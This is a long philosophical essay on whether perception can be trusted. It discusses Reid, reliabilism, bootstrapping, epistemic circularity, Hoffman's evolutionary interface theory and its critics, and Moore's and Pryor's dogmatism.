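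A skeptic can agree with Reid that all of these sources are in the same position and conclude that she should trust none of them. Reid would object that she is using reason to reach this conclusion. But she might be showing only that her opponents' standards lead to it, in which case she need not accept those standards herself. Reid's argument doesn't help against this skeptic, because it shows only that we should trust either all of the sources or none of them.

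A skeptic who distrusts only the senses could say that they really are less secure than our other faculties. Even a lifelong dreamer is right that it looks to her as if there is a cup, so the dream casts no doubt on introspection. And people can argue with their eyes shut, but not without reason. This is a fair reply about introspection and reason, but it is weaker for memory. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who seemed to remember a longer past. That possibility casts as much doubt on memory as the dream does on the senses, and anyone who follows an argument of any length has to remember how it began. So I think Reid is right on the limited but important point that a skeptic who distrusts only the senses needs a better reason than the lack of an independent proof.

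### Reliabilism and the deceived double

Reliabilists think that the demand for a proof is a mistake from the start, because the woman's eyes only have to be reliable.

Alston takes "reliable" to mean that perception would mostly produce true beliefs in the kinds of situation people normally find themselves in. It need not do so in every conceivable situation, such as a world run by a deceiving demon. He also notes that one belief can belong to several types, which may not all be equally reliable. The belief that there is a tree ahead, for example, is about a tree, about something close by, and about the surroundings in general.

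In the early 1980s, Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised what philosophers now call the new evil demon problem. Suppose that the woman in the kitchen has a double in another world, where a demon has given her exactly the same experiences all her life. When the woman sees a cup, her double seems to see one too, and believes that it is there. The double checks her beliefs just as carefully as the woman does, but nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, so the process that produces them is unreliable. According to simple reliabilism, the woman's beliefs are justified and her double's are not. Yet the double seems just as reasonable. The old demon problem was whether we can know that we are not deceived. Even if we can, the new problem remains, because it is about whether a deceived person's beliefs can be justified.

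One reply is that the double is blameless but not justified, like a driver who carefully follows a misprinted map. But suppose the demon forces a second victim to ignore her experience and believe whatever would be pleasant. She is blameless too, and her beliefs are no less reliable than the double's. The double still seems more reasonable, so the double must be more than blameless.

A reliabilist could instead judge the double's way of forming beliefs by how well it works in our world. She is then justified, because relying on visual experience works well here. But her justification then depends on how things are in a world she has never been in. This verdict also assumes that our own world is not the demon's. If we are the victims, then by the same test neither we nor our doubles are justified.

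People seem to call a belief justified for at least two reasons. The belief may be a sensible response to how things seem to the believer, or it may come from a process that tends to get things right. The double's beliefs are justified in the first way but not the second. Reliabilism explains only the second kind of justification.

### Ten cards

Suppose a woman who has never considered whether her colour vision is any good tests it with ten coloured cards. The first card looks red to her, and she believes that it is red. She then reasons that the card looked red and is red, so she saw its colour correctly. She does this with all ten cards, scores ten out of ten, and concludes that her colour vision is excellent.

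If her colour vision is good, she will score ten. If a fault in her eyes makes blue cards look green, she will believe that a blue card is green, mark herself correct, and again score ten. She will score ten even if her eyes produce colours at random, because she uses the same look both to answer the question and to mark the answer.

Bayes's rule gives the same result. She is certain to score ten whether her colour vision is good or bad, so the score should leave a confidence of 0.5 unchanged, just as a glint that is equally common on china and wax would.

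Jonathan Vogel used a similar case against reliabilism in 2000. His character Roxanne believes whatever her car's petrol gauge shows, without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full", for example, and that the tank is full. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If it is in fact reliable, so is every step of her reasoning, from reading the dial to believing the gauge to using induction. A reliabilist seems to have to say that she now knows the gauge is reliable, though she has learned nothing about its reliability. Vogel calls this bootstrapping.

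Cohen (2002) argues that the problem affects any theory, not just reliabilism, on which a source can give people knowledge before they know it is reliable, since they could then use that knowledge to conclude that the source is reliable. He calls the result easy knowledge. Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, raises the same objection to both reliabilism and the view that experience justifies belief by itself.

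The obvious remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. But this is very close to step 2 of the skeptical argument, and nobody seems able to meet the requirement for the senses. A weaker rule, that they must know both that the source is reliable and what it tells them, in either order, is not enough. As James Van Cleve pointed out, the woman could still go through her ten cards, and would acquire all of her knowledge at the end instead of bit by bit. Jackson also argues, in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, that the issue is which justification comes first.

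Reliabilists have tried to keep their theory while rejecting the easy knowledge. *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge* blames the problem on too crude an idea of what "reliable" means. One way to develop this thought is to assess the woman's whole procedure instead of its separate steps. She compares a source with itself, and anyone who does this will approve good and bad sources alike, so the procedure is a poor way to find out which sources are reliable. The reliabilist then has to explain why this is the right description of what she does, and has to avoid condemning every track record for perception as a whole, since that too compares perception with perception.

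### Better tests with the same eyes

The ten-card test is so bad that it may mislead us about what is wrong with other circular tests. Suppose a friend shuffles the cards, shows them to the woman again, and compares her answers with the first ones. If the cards come in four colours and she sees one of these at random each time, the chance that all ten answers match is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If someone with good eyes always gives the same answer for the same card, a perfect match should raise her confidence that her eyes are good rather than random from 0.5 to about 0.999999.

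However, a match does not rule out a fault that always makes blue look green. To detect that, the friend can print the name of each card's colour on the back in black ink. The woman will call a card green, turn it over, and read "blue". She will have used her sight, though not her colour vision, to find the fault in her sight.

All these tests use perception, but they could detect different faults. The ten-card test could detect none, the second look could detect random error, and the printed names could also detect many kinds of consistent error. No test could detect a fault that affected the cards, the printing and the friend's voice so that they always agreed, and a skeptical hypothesis describes a fault of this kind.

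The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Robert Nozick's proposal that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. The woman with the ten cards fails this condition, because she would think well of her colour vision even if it were bad. Goldman suggested that our belief in the reliability of sight might pass, because if sight were unreliable, it would probably be randomly unreliable, and we would notice the contradictions. But it isn't clear that random error is the most likely alternative. If sight would have gone wrong in a consistent way, our belief fails Nozick's condition too.

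### Harmless and harmful circles

Michael Bergmann thinks whether a circle is harmful depends on whether the person has doubts. If an optician has told the woman that her colour vision is probably faulty, she has a defeater for every belief she forms about the colour of a card, and she cannot remove it with more beliefs of the same kind. But if she has no doubts, and no reason for any, her beliefs about the cards may be justified, and so may a belief in her own reliability based on them. Most people never seriously doubt their senses as a whole, so for them the circle is harmless. Bergmann also follows Reid in thinking people can know directly, by common sense, that their faculties are reliable.

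*Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006) disputes this defence. One difficulty is that common sense is itself a faculty, and people could seemingly know that it is reliable only by using common sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the example of Roxanne is also awkward for Bergmann. She is merely ignorant about her gauge and has no doubts about it, yet her procedure still seems worthless.

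Matthias Steup draws the line elsewhere in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* He says it is foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, since it is plainly unreliable, and dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable just because he says so. But if a witness gives a great deal of testimony, a critical listener can use it to judge how reliable he is. A witness who describes a whole week in detail has many chances to contradict himself. If he never does, that is some evidence that he is reliable, even though all of it came from him. Our senses are much more like this witness than like the woman with the ten cards.

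Unlike Bergmann, Steup thinks that an experience justifies a belief only if the person also has evidence that such experiences are reliable, mostly memories of how rarely they have misled her. He denies that she must have this evidence first, since a child could acquire the evidence and the justified beliefs together as she grows up. This fits how people learn, but it is still open to Van Cleve's objection unless Steup also requires the evidence to be of the critical kind. Even then, a lack of contradiction among experiences would not prove that they are reliable, just as a witness's consistency does not prove that his story is true.

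Another possibility is that the real mistake is to trust a doubtful source in the first place, and that self-testing is not especially bad. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) defends a qualified version of this view. Suppose the woman with the cards is 50 per cent confident that her eyes are perfect, and thinks that if they are not, they pick one of the four colours at random. When the first card looks red, her confidence that it is red should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.625. She is not entitled to write down that the card *is* red, and so cannot count it as a success. If she does, she has made her mistake before drawing any conclusion about her eyes. If this is correct, the question about perception is how much confidence a person may have in it to begin with, not whether it can test itself.

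### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers since antiquity have worried about a more general version of this circle, the problem of the criterion. It seems people first need to know which sources of belief are reliable in order to know which beliefs are true. But to know which sources are reliable, they first need to know that some beliefs from those sources are true. They could check one source against another, but the second source needs checking too. Since nobody has infinitely many sources, they end up in a circle like the one Sextus described.

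Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem in the twentieth century, put it as two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide whether we know? Apart from skepticism, he saw only two ways to respond. A particularist begins with examples of knowledge, such as knowing that there is a cup on the table, and looks for criteria that fit them. A methodist begins with a criterion, such as that all knowledge of the world must come from the senses, and uses it to decide which of her beliefs count as knowledge.

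Chisholm, a particularist, objected that a methodist has no good way to choose a criterion without consulting examples. A particularist has a similar difficulty, since a believer in crystal balls could begin with the example that the ball was right on Tuesday. Chisholm admitted that his approach begged the question, but he thought every approach did. Steup rejects both ways of starting because he thinks people acquire some grasp of the criteria and the examples together when they learn what knowledge is.

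Writers on the forum LessWrong have also discussed the problem. Worley (2021), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, imagines someone who wants to know whether a sandwich is exactly three inches tall. She uses a ruler, but she has to know that the ruler is accurate and that she can trust her eyes and brain to read it. Worley thinks the problem has no solution, and that methodists are really particularists who take a criterion on faith instead of an example. He recommends a kind of pragmatism in which people assume whatever works well enough for their purposes while remembering that they have not justified it. He infers that all knowledge depends on some purpose.

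That last step is doubtful. A reviewer of Worley's later book, *Fundamental Uncertainty*, mostly agrees that circularity leaves our knowledge uncertain and that we rely on practical assumptions, but denies that truth therefore depends on what we care about. Someone's purposes may explain why she measures the sandwich, but they do not affect how tall it is. TAG, a commenter on Worley's post, objected that people can see directly whether a prediction has succeeded but cannot step outside their own beliefs to see whether these correspond to reality. So pragmatism solves an easier problem than the original one.

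Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, had proposed a different answer in an earlier essay, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He says he never stops asking for justification, even of his own brain or his most basic principles of reasoning, though he has only that brain and those principles to examine them with. When asked why he expects the future to resemble the past, he eventually answers that this expectation has usually worked, which is circular. But he thinks this differs from the circularity of a piece of paper with "Trust me" written on it, because he is willing to change any principle that does badly when he examines it. He admits that he relies on common sense to tell the two kinds of circle apart. He may be able to distinguish them by whether the examination could have gone badly, which was possible in the ten-card test but not with the printed names.

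TAG replied that this gives people a reason to keep using their principles, but no reason to think they are any good. A person's best available method may still be a bad one. Abram Demski defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing between using a rule and asserting it. Yudkowsky uses induction when he examines induction, but he does not take "induction works" as a premise. As Lewis Carroll's Tortoise showed, everyone has to use some rules without taking them as premises. The distinction explains why Yudkowsky isn't simply assuming his conclusion, but someone who used a bad rule to examine that same rule could offer the same defense.

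Demski was more critical of Worley. He argued that the problem of the criterion mixes up several questions, including how to answer a skeptic, how people acquire knowledge, and what they ought to believe. Part of the puzzle is the regress of reasons, and Demski thinks we should give up one of the assumptions that produce it instead of treating the result as a deep mystery. Another part comes from a desire for certainty, which people content with degrees of confidence need not share. Worley granted that he had conflated the problem with a broader claim about uncertainty.

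Replacing certainty with probability helps somewhat, since the woman in the kitchen can be 99 per cent confident that her cup is there without claiming to have refuted the skeptic. But to reach that confidence she needs some initial confidence that she is not dreaming, and matching cards cannot give her that.

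## Whether evolution favours accurate perception

Many people think that evolution gives us a reason to trust our senses. An animal that saw a rabbit where there was a tiger would probably have died before having young, so our ancestors must mostly have seen what was there. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer wrote that vision is useful "only if it is reasonably accurate", and *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, quotes several other specialists who agree with him.

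This argument is epistemically circular as an answer to someone who doubts her senses altogether, because biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils and living animals. But it could still be a useful test, since the theory of evolution might have implied that the senses are badly misleading. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks it does imply this.

Hoffman's interface theory of perception starts from the idea that natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction. Selection therefore favours accurate perception only when it helps with one of these, and it can favour inaccurate perception for the same reason. He compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue, rectangular and in the corner of the screen, but the file is none of these things. The icon is useful partly because it hides the circuits. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields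 and colleagues, 2020), which Hoffman co-wrote, calls space-time "our four-dimensional desktop" and physical objects its icons. On this view, experience does not resemble the world even in structure.

Two files in the same desktop folder may be far apart on the disk, but clicking on the icon for a letter still opens the letter. So Hoffman can allow that perception is a good guide to what will happen next, while denying that cups and tables, as people perceive them, exist when nobody is perceiving them.

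### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

The theorem concerns a creature that must choose among several territories. The world can be in various states, such as containing one kind of food or another. Each state has a prior probability and a payoff, which measures how much it would add to the creature's fitness. A perceptual map determines which percept, or sensory state, each state of the world produces, and several states can produce the same percept. The creature has one percept for each territory and uses these percepts to choose.

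A creature that follows the "truth" strategy uses Bayes's rule to find the most likely state behind each percept, then picks the percept whose most likely state has the highest payoff. A creature that follows the "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that might be behind a percept, weighted by probability, and picks the percept with the highest average.

Suppose a red berry is ripe with probability 0.4, unripe with probability 0.3 and hollow with probability 0.3. A ripe berry is worth 5 points, and an unripe or hollow one is worth nothing. A brown nut is always worth 3. A creature using the truth strategy assumes the berry is ripe, since that is the most likely state, and picks it because 5 is more than 3. A creature using the fitness-only strategy picks the nut, because the berry is worth only 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average. Over a hundred meals, the first creature can expect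 about 200 points and the second gets 300.

This example depends on counting unripe and hollow berries as different states. If we counted them together as bad berries, the most likely state behind the red percept would be a bad berry, with probability 0.6, and the truth strategy would pick the nut too. This is odd for a strategy meant to represent accuracy, since the creature's eyes are the same however we classify bad berries.

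Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3, in which the best food is rare. One percept usually means the food worth 4 and has an average payoff of 5. The other usually means the food worth 3, but its average payoff is 6.6 because one time in five it comes from the food worth 20. An organism using the truth strategy ignores this chance and picks the first percept.

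In the proof, a creature that picks the percept with the highest average payoff does at least as well with its first choice, on average, as one that picks in any other way, and strictly better unless both strategies favour the same percept. The estimated chance that they favour the same one is 2/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts. The theorem therefore states that, over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the probability that fitness-only strictly dominates truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This bound is zero for three percepts, a half for five, and about 0.98 for a hundred. In a very large population, a strategy that is strictly dominated in this sense dies out.

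This estimate treats the two favourites as unrelated, which is doubtful when percepts are informative. If a percept leaves little doubt about the state of the world, the most likely state contributes most of the average, and the two strategies will usually agree. If each percept came from only one state, they would always agree. The bound therefore assumes that many states produce each percept, and the theorem does not count against a creature that can tell all states apart.

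### Choosing well and perceiving accurately

The two creatures also have the same perceptual map, so they see the same red and the same brown, and they use the same probabilities. They differ only in how they choose, so the theorem compares two rules for choosing rather than an accurate sense with an inaccurate one.

A third creature might believe exactly what the evidence supports: the berry is ripe with probability 0.4, unripe with probability 0.3 and hollow with probability 0.3. If it multiplies these probabilities by the payoffs, it will pick the nut. It seems at least as concerned with truth as a creature that concludes outright that the berry is ripe, yet it behaves exactly like the fitness-only creature. The fitness-only creature also needs accurate probabilities. If it assumed that nine in ten red berries were ripe, it would value each at 4.5 and do as badly as the truth strategy.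 However, selection could simply produce creatures that like nuts, and they would do just as well in this one choice without any probabilities.

*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) makes the related objection that the theorem's basic result is circular, because evolution favours whatever improves fitness. This is fair to the first step of the proof, which amounts to saying that the highest average is the highest. It is less fair to the theorem as a whole, because the claim that acting on the most likely state is a poor policy is not true by definition, though decision theorists would not find it surprising.

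Hoffman and his co-authors reply that they do not believe perception works out the state of an objective world. They assumed that it does in order to compare the two strategies, and *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), the published version, presents the theorem as showing what follows from that assumption. But their argument counts only against creatures that settle on the single most likely state. As they acknowledge, Bayesian models of vision can use other rules, such as taking an average. The theorem gives no reason to doubt the view that perception provides accurate probabilities and a separate process weighs them against payoffs.

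### Payoffs that rise and then fall

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* has a better argument, which does concern what creatures perceive. Prakash and colleagues imagine a creature that sees only light grey and dark grey. If more food is always better, the creature does well to see light grey where there is a lot and dark grey where there is little, so its percepts preserve the order of the amounts. But if a medium amount is best, a rival that sees light grey for medium amounts and dark grey for very small and very large ones will know where to eat, although its percepts scramble the order. Payoffs like this are common. For example, people die if the air contains too little or too much oxygen, and the paper gives the safe range as 19.5 to 23.5 per cent.

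Hoffman's creatures need not perceive payoffs accurately either. In a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he described experiences as good-enough solutions to the problem of getting more fitness points than competitors.

The paper then counts payoff functions, which assign payoffs to states. With ten amounts of food and ten levels of payoff, about 6.5 billion functions reach the top level at least once. Only about 97,000 of these either never fall or never rise as the amount of food increases. This proportion approaches zero as the numbers of states and levels increase. The paper proves similar results for three other kinds of structure, which matter for perceiving rearrangements, rotations and probabilities, and concludes that the probability of perceiving any of the four structures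 accurately is zero.

This assumes that every payoff function is equally likely. Most of these functions vary erratically, so that nine grams of salt might be ideal, ten fatal and eleven nearly ideal again. The authors defend the assumption as the only unbiased one, and ask anyone who prefers another to explain why natural selection requires it. One explanation is that payoffs tend to change gradually, because a body that copes with nine grams will usually cope with ten, since its chemistry is almost the same. But a gradual payoff can still rise and then fall, as it does with oxygen, so the authors can make their main point without counting functions.

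A more serious difficulty is that human perception does not seem to work like this. Baths at 10 and 50 degrees are both bad for bathers. If our sense of temperature had evolved as an interface for bathing, they might feel the same, but one feels cold and the other hot. Similarly, sounds with higher pressure sound louder, although the loudest sounds are not the best ones for us. The authors discuss loudness and suggest that people also perceive pressure readings, so the match is between two sets of perceptions, not between perception and the world. But if instrument readings reveal nothing about the structure of the world, neither do the readings that gave the safe range for oxygen.

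### One pair of eyes for many purposes

Someone who could feel only that a bath was bad would not know whether to add hot or cold water. Prakash and colleagues themselves point out that a eucalyptus leaf is food to a hungry koala, poison to a hungry person, and useless to either when looking for a mate. But a koala has to use the same eyes for every purpose, and several critics have built models around this fact.

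In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Martínez begins by rebuilding Hoffman's model. A creature senses the colour of a banana on a scale from green, through yellow, to black. It sorts the colour into one of four signals and picks the banana with the highest-ranked signal. When yellow bananas are the most nutritious, the best sorting that preserves the order of the colours earns an average of about 0.48 out of 1, and the best that scrambles the order earns 0.67. This agrees with Hoffman. But part of the gap comes from requiring a creature with ordered signals to prefer the signal at one end of the scale, so that it picks black bananas over yellow ones. It would do better if it could prefer a signal in the middle.

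Martínez bases his own model on a decision that some bark beetles face. The creature has two possible responses, and which is better depends on the context. The part that does the sensing has no information about the context, so it cannot determine which response is more useful. The creature does best when this part sends a good deal of information about the sensed feature itself to a later stage, which chooses the response. Martínez concludes that Hoffman's argument works only for very simple creatures that act on a single cue.

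Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) used evolutionary simulations to test a similar idea in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They imagine a frog that needs moderately salty pools for its eggs but finds the best food in fresh water. If its eyes only distinguished good places for eggs from bad ones, a hungry frog could not tell fresh pools from very salty ones.

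In the simulations, a resource comes in eleven amounts, and each creature sees every amount as either red or green. In each generation, 1,000 creatures make 100 choices each. Those that earn more tend to leave more offspring, and the offspring occasionally mutate. A creature knows which payoff function applies to each choice, but it cannot change which amounts it sees as red or green. The researchers call its perception veridical, or accurate, if all the amounts it sees as red are smaller than all those it sees as green, or the other way round. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of payoff functions, and excluded functions that only rise or only fall.

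After 1,500 generations, the most common type of creature had accurate perception in 8 per cent of runs with one payoff function, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

This result assumes that a creature's goals do not change how things look to it. The researchers defend this by noting that two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but they admit that psychologists still dispute the assumption. The payoffs also change gradually, so the amounts that can share a colour with the least loss are usually neighbours. If the payoffs were as irregular as most of those counted above, creatures would gain nothing by giving neighbouring amounts the same colour. Being veridical in this sense only requires telling smaller amounts from larger ones.

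Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a more general result. He considers a creature with one fixed way of sorting states of the world into percepts, which it uses for many tasks. It can estimate its payoffs perfectly if and only if any two states that share a percept have the same payoffs in every task. Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions it needs but never reduce it. If it has too few percepts, the best it can do is to group together the states whose payoffs are most alike across its tasks. If it has only one task, the best arrangement can be an interface of the kind Hoffman describes.

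But percepts can mark the right distinctions without resembling the things they distinguish. Dalla Riva's result holds however the percepts are relabelled, so the woman who hears temperatures as scrambled notes could meet his condition perfectly. If he is right, creatures with many tasks will tend to evolve senses that can support reliable beliefs, but his theorem gives no reason to expect the order of their experiences to match the order of things. Evolution may still favour such a match, because an orderly code lets a creature judge cases it has not met before. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, also argues that perception can be truthful about relations, and that evolution should favour this.

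### When seeing less pays

Changing environments may matter as well as changing goals. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) cites on this point a 2026 article by J. Mattes that uses Berke and colleagues' published code and data. Suppose that the best salt level for a frog's eggs shifts over the years. A frog that sees only how far a pool is from the old ideal will confuse pools that are slightly too salty with pools that are not salty enough, and one of these may now be the best place for its eggs. A frog that can tell which pools are saltier can learn to prefer a different level.

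Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues' own model has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and in one of its tasks a creature has to name the first digit. Suppose one creature can tell the pair 00 and 01 from the pair 10 and 11, but cannot tell the members of a pair apart. It has one bit of information, enough to narrow four possibilities to two, and it is always right about the first digit. Another creature recognises 01 and 11 exactly but confuses 00 with 10. It has 1.5 bits on average but is right only 75 per cent of the time, because 00 and 10 begin with different digits. So the creature with more information about the world does worse at this task.

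However, neither of these creatures makes all the distinctions the other does. The researchers also compared every pair in which one way of sorting the states keeps all the distinctions of the other and adds more. In these 135 comparisons, the best score available with the finer sorting was higher 90 times and equal 45 times. It can't be lower in a model of any size, because a creature can always ignore a distinction it does not need.

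Seeing less can still be better if taking in information carries a penalty. In the same model, a creature that makes no distinctions at all can guess the first digit and be right half the time. One that recognises only 11 gets about 0.81 bits of information and is right 75 per cent of the time. If each bit lowers the score by more than about 0.31, where a perfect score is 1, the first creature does better. These scores measure success at a task, not numbers of offspring, so the model does not show which creatures would spread.

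Real senses have costs and limits, so we should expect them to leave much out. But Hoffman and his colleagues claim that perception fails to preserve the world's structure even within the range where it works. The models support this claim for creatures with one or a few purposes but count against it for creatures with many, and people use their eyes for many purposes. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) goes further and argues that vision needs accurate internal models because shortcuts cannot do its job.

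### Whether the theory undermines itself

The theory of evolution is about bodies, genes and food. If these are only icons, it is unclear why anyone should believe the theory Hoffman uses to show that they are icons. *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, a commentary by the Psychonomic Society, says that the interface theory contradicts itself and ends in solipsism, which it describes as the view that one can know only that one's own mind exists. The charge of contradiction is more serious than the charge of solipsism, which seems wrong because Hoffman thinks there is a world behind the icons, though a mental one.

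Hoffman and Chetan Prakash raise the problem themselves in *Objects of consciousness* (2014). They reply that the core of evolution is an abstract algorithm of variation, selection and retention, and Prakash and colleagues add that this requires no commitment to DNA or organisms. But an abstract algorithm implies nothing about human perception unless human perception developed in that way, and the evidence that it did, such as fossils, comes through the senses.

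Hoffman also replies that his argument about perception does not extend to logic and mathematics. He thinks that selection would favour some skill in these, because two bites of an apple are worth more than one. This may protect the proof of his theorem. However, logic and mathematics can establish only that certain strategies would win if selection worked on payoffs of a certain kind, not that selection did work in that way. The apple example also seems to help his opponents, because a creature can hardly benefit from knowing that two is more than one unless it can perceive whether there are two bites or one.

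A more modest version of Hoffman's argument avoids the contradiction. He could argue that evolution does not support the senses in the way that people who use it to defend them believe. He would not have to accept the theory himself. But if this argument succeeded, it would show only that evolution is no reason to trust the senses. It would not show that cups are icons, because that conclusion depends on the theory of evolution being true.

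Even the modest version succeeds only in part. It shows that the story of the rabbit and the tiger is too simple, because some useful percepts do not preserve the order of the things perceived. A defender of the senses can answer that animals use one set of senses for many purposes, and that under these conditions the successful ones are mostly those that can tell apart the things that matter to them. But we know this from watching animals such as frogs and koalas, so the answer already relies on the senses.

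## Experience as a reason that needs no prior premise

People who try to support the senses with a second look, a friend's report or the theory of evolution have to use the senses to do it. Some philosophers think this matters less than it seems to, because people can reasonably believe what they see without such support. On this view, an experience of a cup is already a reason to believe that there is a cup. The person need not first accept that her senses are reliable, or even that there is a world outside her mind.

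### Moore's hands

This view goes back to a 1939 lecture in which the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore claimed to prove that there are things outside our minds. He held up one hand and then the other, saying that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that external objects exist. Wright (2002), in *Antisceptics simple and subtle*, remarks that this short argument follows a very slow discussion of what "external" means, and that everyone who reads it for the first time feels that it begs the question.

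Moore thought a good proof had to meet three conditions. The premises had to differ from the conclusion, the conclusion had to follow from them, and he had to know that they were true. He compared his proof of an external world to proving that a page has three misprints by pointing to each one, which nobody would object to. But someone who doubts that there are misprints does not usually doubt that there is a page, whereas someone who doubts that there is an external world will not grant that Moore has hands. Moore admitted that he could not prove he had hands, but said that he could still know it.

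Perhaps the proof's only fault is that it cannot persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion. Crispin Wright thinks it has a more serious fault, which is that experience supports the premise only for someone who already has a right to accept the conclusion. If Wright is mistaken, a person with no such doubts might learn that there is an external world by looking at her own hands.

### Pryor's dogmatism

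James Pryor built a theory of perception on Moore's idea that people can know things they cannot prove. In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) argues that an experience as of p gives a person immediate justification for believing p, which stands unless she has a defeater. He calls this view dogmatism. Here p is a claim about her surroundings, such as that there is a cup on the table. She has an experience "as of" a cup when it looks to her as if there is a cup, whether or not there is one.

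A driver who sees her fuel gauge pointing to "E" has justification for believing that the tank is empty. This justification is not immediate, because it rests on her justification for believing that the gauge points to "E" and on what she knows about cars. If she sees a light ahead, she also has justification for believing that there is a light ahead, but this justification does not seem to rest on anything comparable.

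Chisholm began with a person's justified belief that something appears to her to be so. Pryor thinks that for perception to justify her belief, she only needs to have the experience, and need not notice it or form a belief about it. He compares this with a person who is justified in believing two things together, and so in believing either of them. That person does not have to reason from the premise that she has a justified belief in both.

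Pryor allows that such justification is fallible and that people can lose it. He distinguishes being justified in a belief from being able to defend it, and quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a little child who has a good character but could not defend it against criticism. So he answers Klein's challenge about stopping points by saying that a believer need not be able to say what makes her stopping point a good one.

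The main argument for dogmatism is that it fits how people ordinarily think. If you ask someone why she believes there is a cup, she says that she can see it. Silins, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, points out that this settles little, since Pryor's opponents agree that seeing justifies the belief and add only that it does so with the help of independent reasons to reject skeptical hypotheses. Silins therefore considers a longer answer, that it looks to Moore as if he has hands and he has good reason to think no demon is deceiving him. The part about the demon seems irrelevant. If it helped justify his belief, he would have to hold the belief partly for that reason, and hardly anyone believes they have hands because they have reason to think no demon is deceiving them.

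### Where the skeptic goes wrong, according to Pryor

A common skeptical argument starts from the premise that nobody can know that a demon is not deceiving her, and concludes that she cannot know that there is a cup. Pryor thinks this argument is hard to turn into one about justification, because even someone deceived by a demon might be justified in believing that she was not. It is therefore unclear why anyone should accept that such a belief can never be justified. He offers the skeptic a better argument, which runs roughly as follows.

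1. If a person has justification for believing that no demon is deceiving her, it rests partly on what she perceives.
2. Perception gives her justification for a belief about the world only if she *already* has justification for believing that no demon is deceiving her.
3. So perception gives her no justification for any belief about the world.

"Already" refers to the order of reasons, not to time. Suppose a detective argues that the butler is the murderer because the murderer was left-handed and so is the butler. He cannot then argue that the murderer was left-handed because the butler did it. He needs a reason to believe the murderer was left-handed that does not depend on the butler's guilt.

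The skeptic's argument fails without this word. If a person merely had to be justified in both beliefs or in neither, she might acquire both justifications together, as coherentists suppose. Pryor thinks Barry Stroud, who wrote an influential defence of the skeptic, relied on the stronger requirement without stating it.

Philosophers who think they can rule out the demon by pure reasoning will reject premise 1, but Pryor grants it for the sake of argument. Dogmatism conflicts with premise 2. If an experience of a cup gives immediate justification, that justification cannot depend on a prior reason to reject the demon. Pryor accepts that people sometimes need to address skeptical hypotheses. If the words "You are a brain in a vat" scrolled across the bottom of a person's visual field, she would need to address that possibility before trusting her eyes again.

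Pryor aims to show people who already find their perceptual beliefs reasonable that they can continue to do so without contradicting anything else they believe about perception. His reply does not refute the skeptic from premises she accepts, and he does not claim that it does. The reply is therefore no stronger than the case for dogmatism.

### How much an experience can justify by itself

A person may see at a glance that the man ahead is a policeman, but she relies on what she knows about uniforms. Pryor therefore limits immediate justification to "perceptually basic" propositions, which she seems to perceive to be true, but not by seeming to perceive that something else is true. Examples are that there is a light ahead, or that there is something solid here. He leaves it to psychologists to find out whether "there is a hand" is perceptually basic, or only "there is a flesh-coloured surface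 of such-and-such a shape".

Wright, in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, argues that the limit on what experience can immediately justify must be much tighter. Someone who takes a good plastic hand for a real one need not be misperceiving anything, because the object really does look like a hand. The same is true of someone who takes a white wall in red light for a red wall. He concludes that an experience can immediately justify only claims such as "here is something that looks like a hand". To conclude that it is a hand, a person would need a further assumption, roughly that external things are mostly as they appear, which is very close to the reliability premise.

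Wright's argument is stronger for hands than for colours. Being a hand involves having flesh and bone inside, which nobody sees by looking at the skin. By contrast, most people would say that someone who sees a white wall as red is seeing its colour wrongly, even if her eyes are working normally. A dogmatist could accept that beliefs about hands need background knowledge and still hold that experience immediately justifies beliefs about shapes, colours and solid things.

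In *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001), Michael Huemer defended phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if it seems to someone that p, she thereby has at least some justification for believing p, as long as she has no defeaters. The principle covers memory, introspection and reasoning as well as perception. If a woman seems to remember having had breakfast, she has some reason to believe that she did. If it seems obvious to her that nothing can be both round and square, she has some reason to believe that too.

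Seemings in this sense differ from beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines have arrowheads pointing in different directions, and one line looks longer even to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. The way the lines look gives her a reason to believe that they are unequal, but her measurement defeats that reason.

Huemer argues that his opponents undermine their own position. Someone who rejects his principle on the basis of an argument relies on the argument's premises seeming true to her. If seemings never justified anything, her rejection would not be justified either. But a reliabilist can agree that she relies on how things seem, and say that she is justified by the reliability of the faculties that make them seem so.

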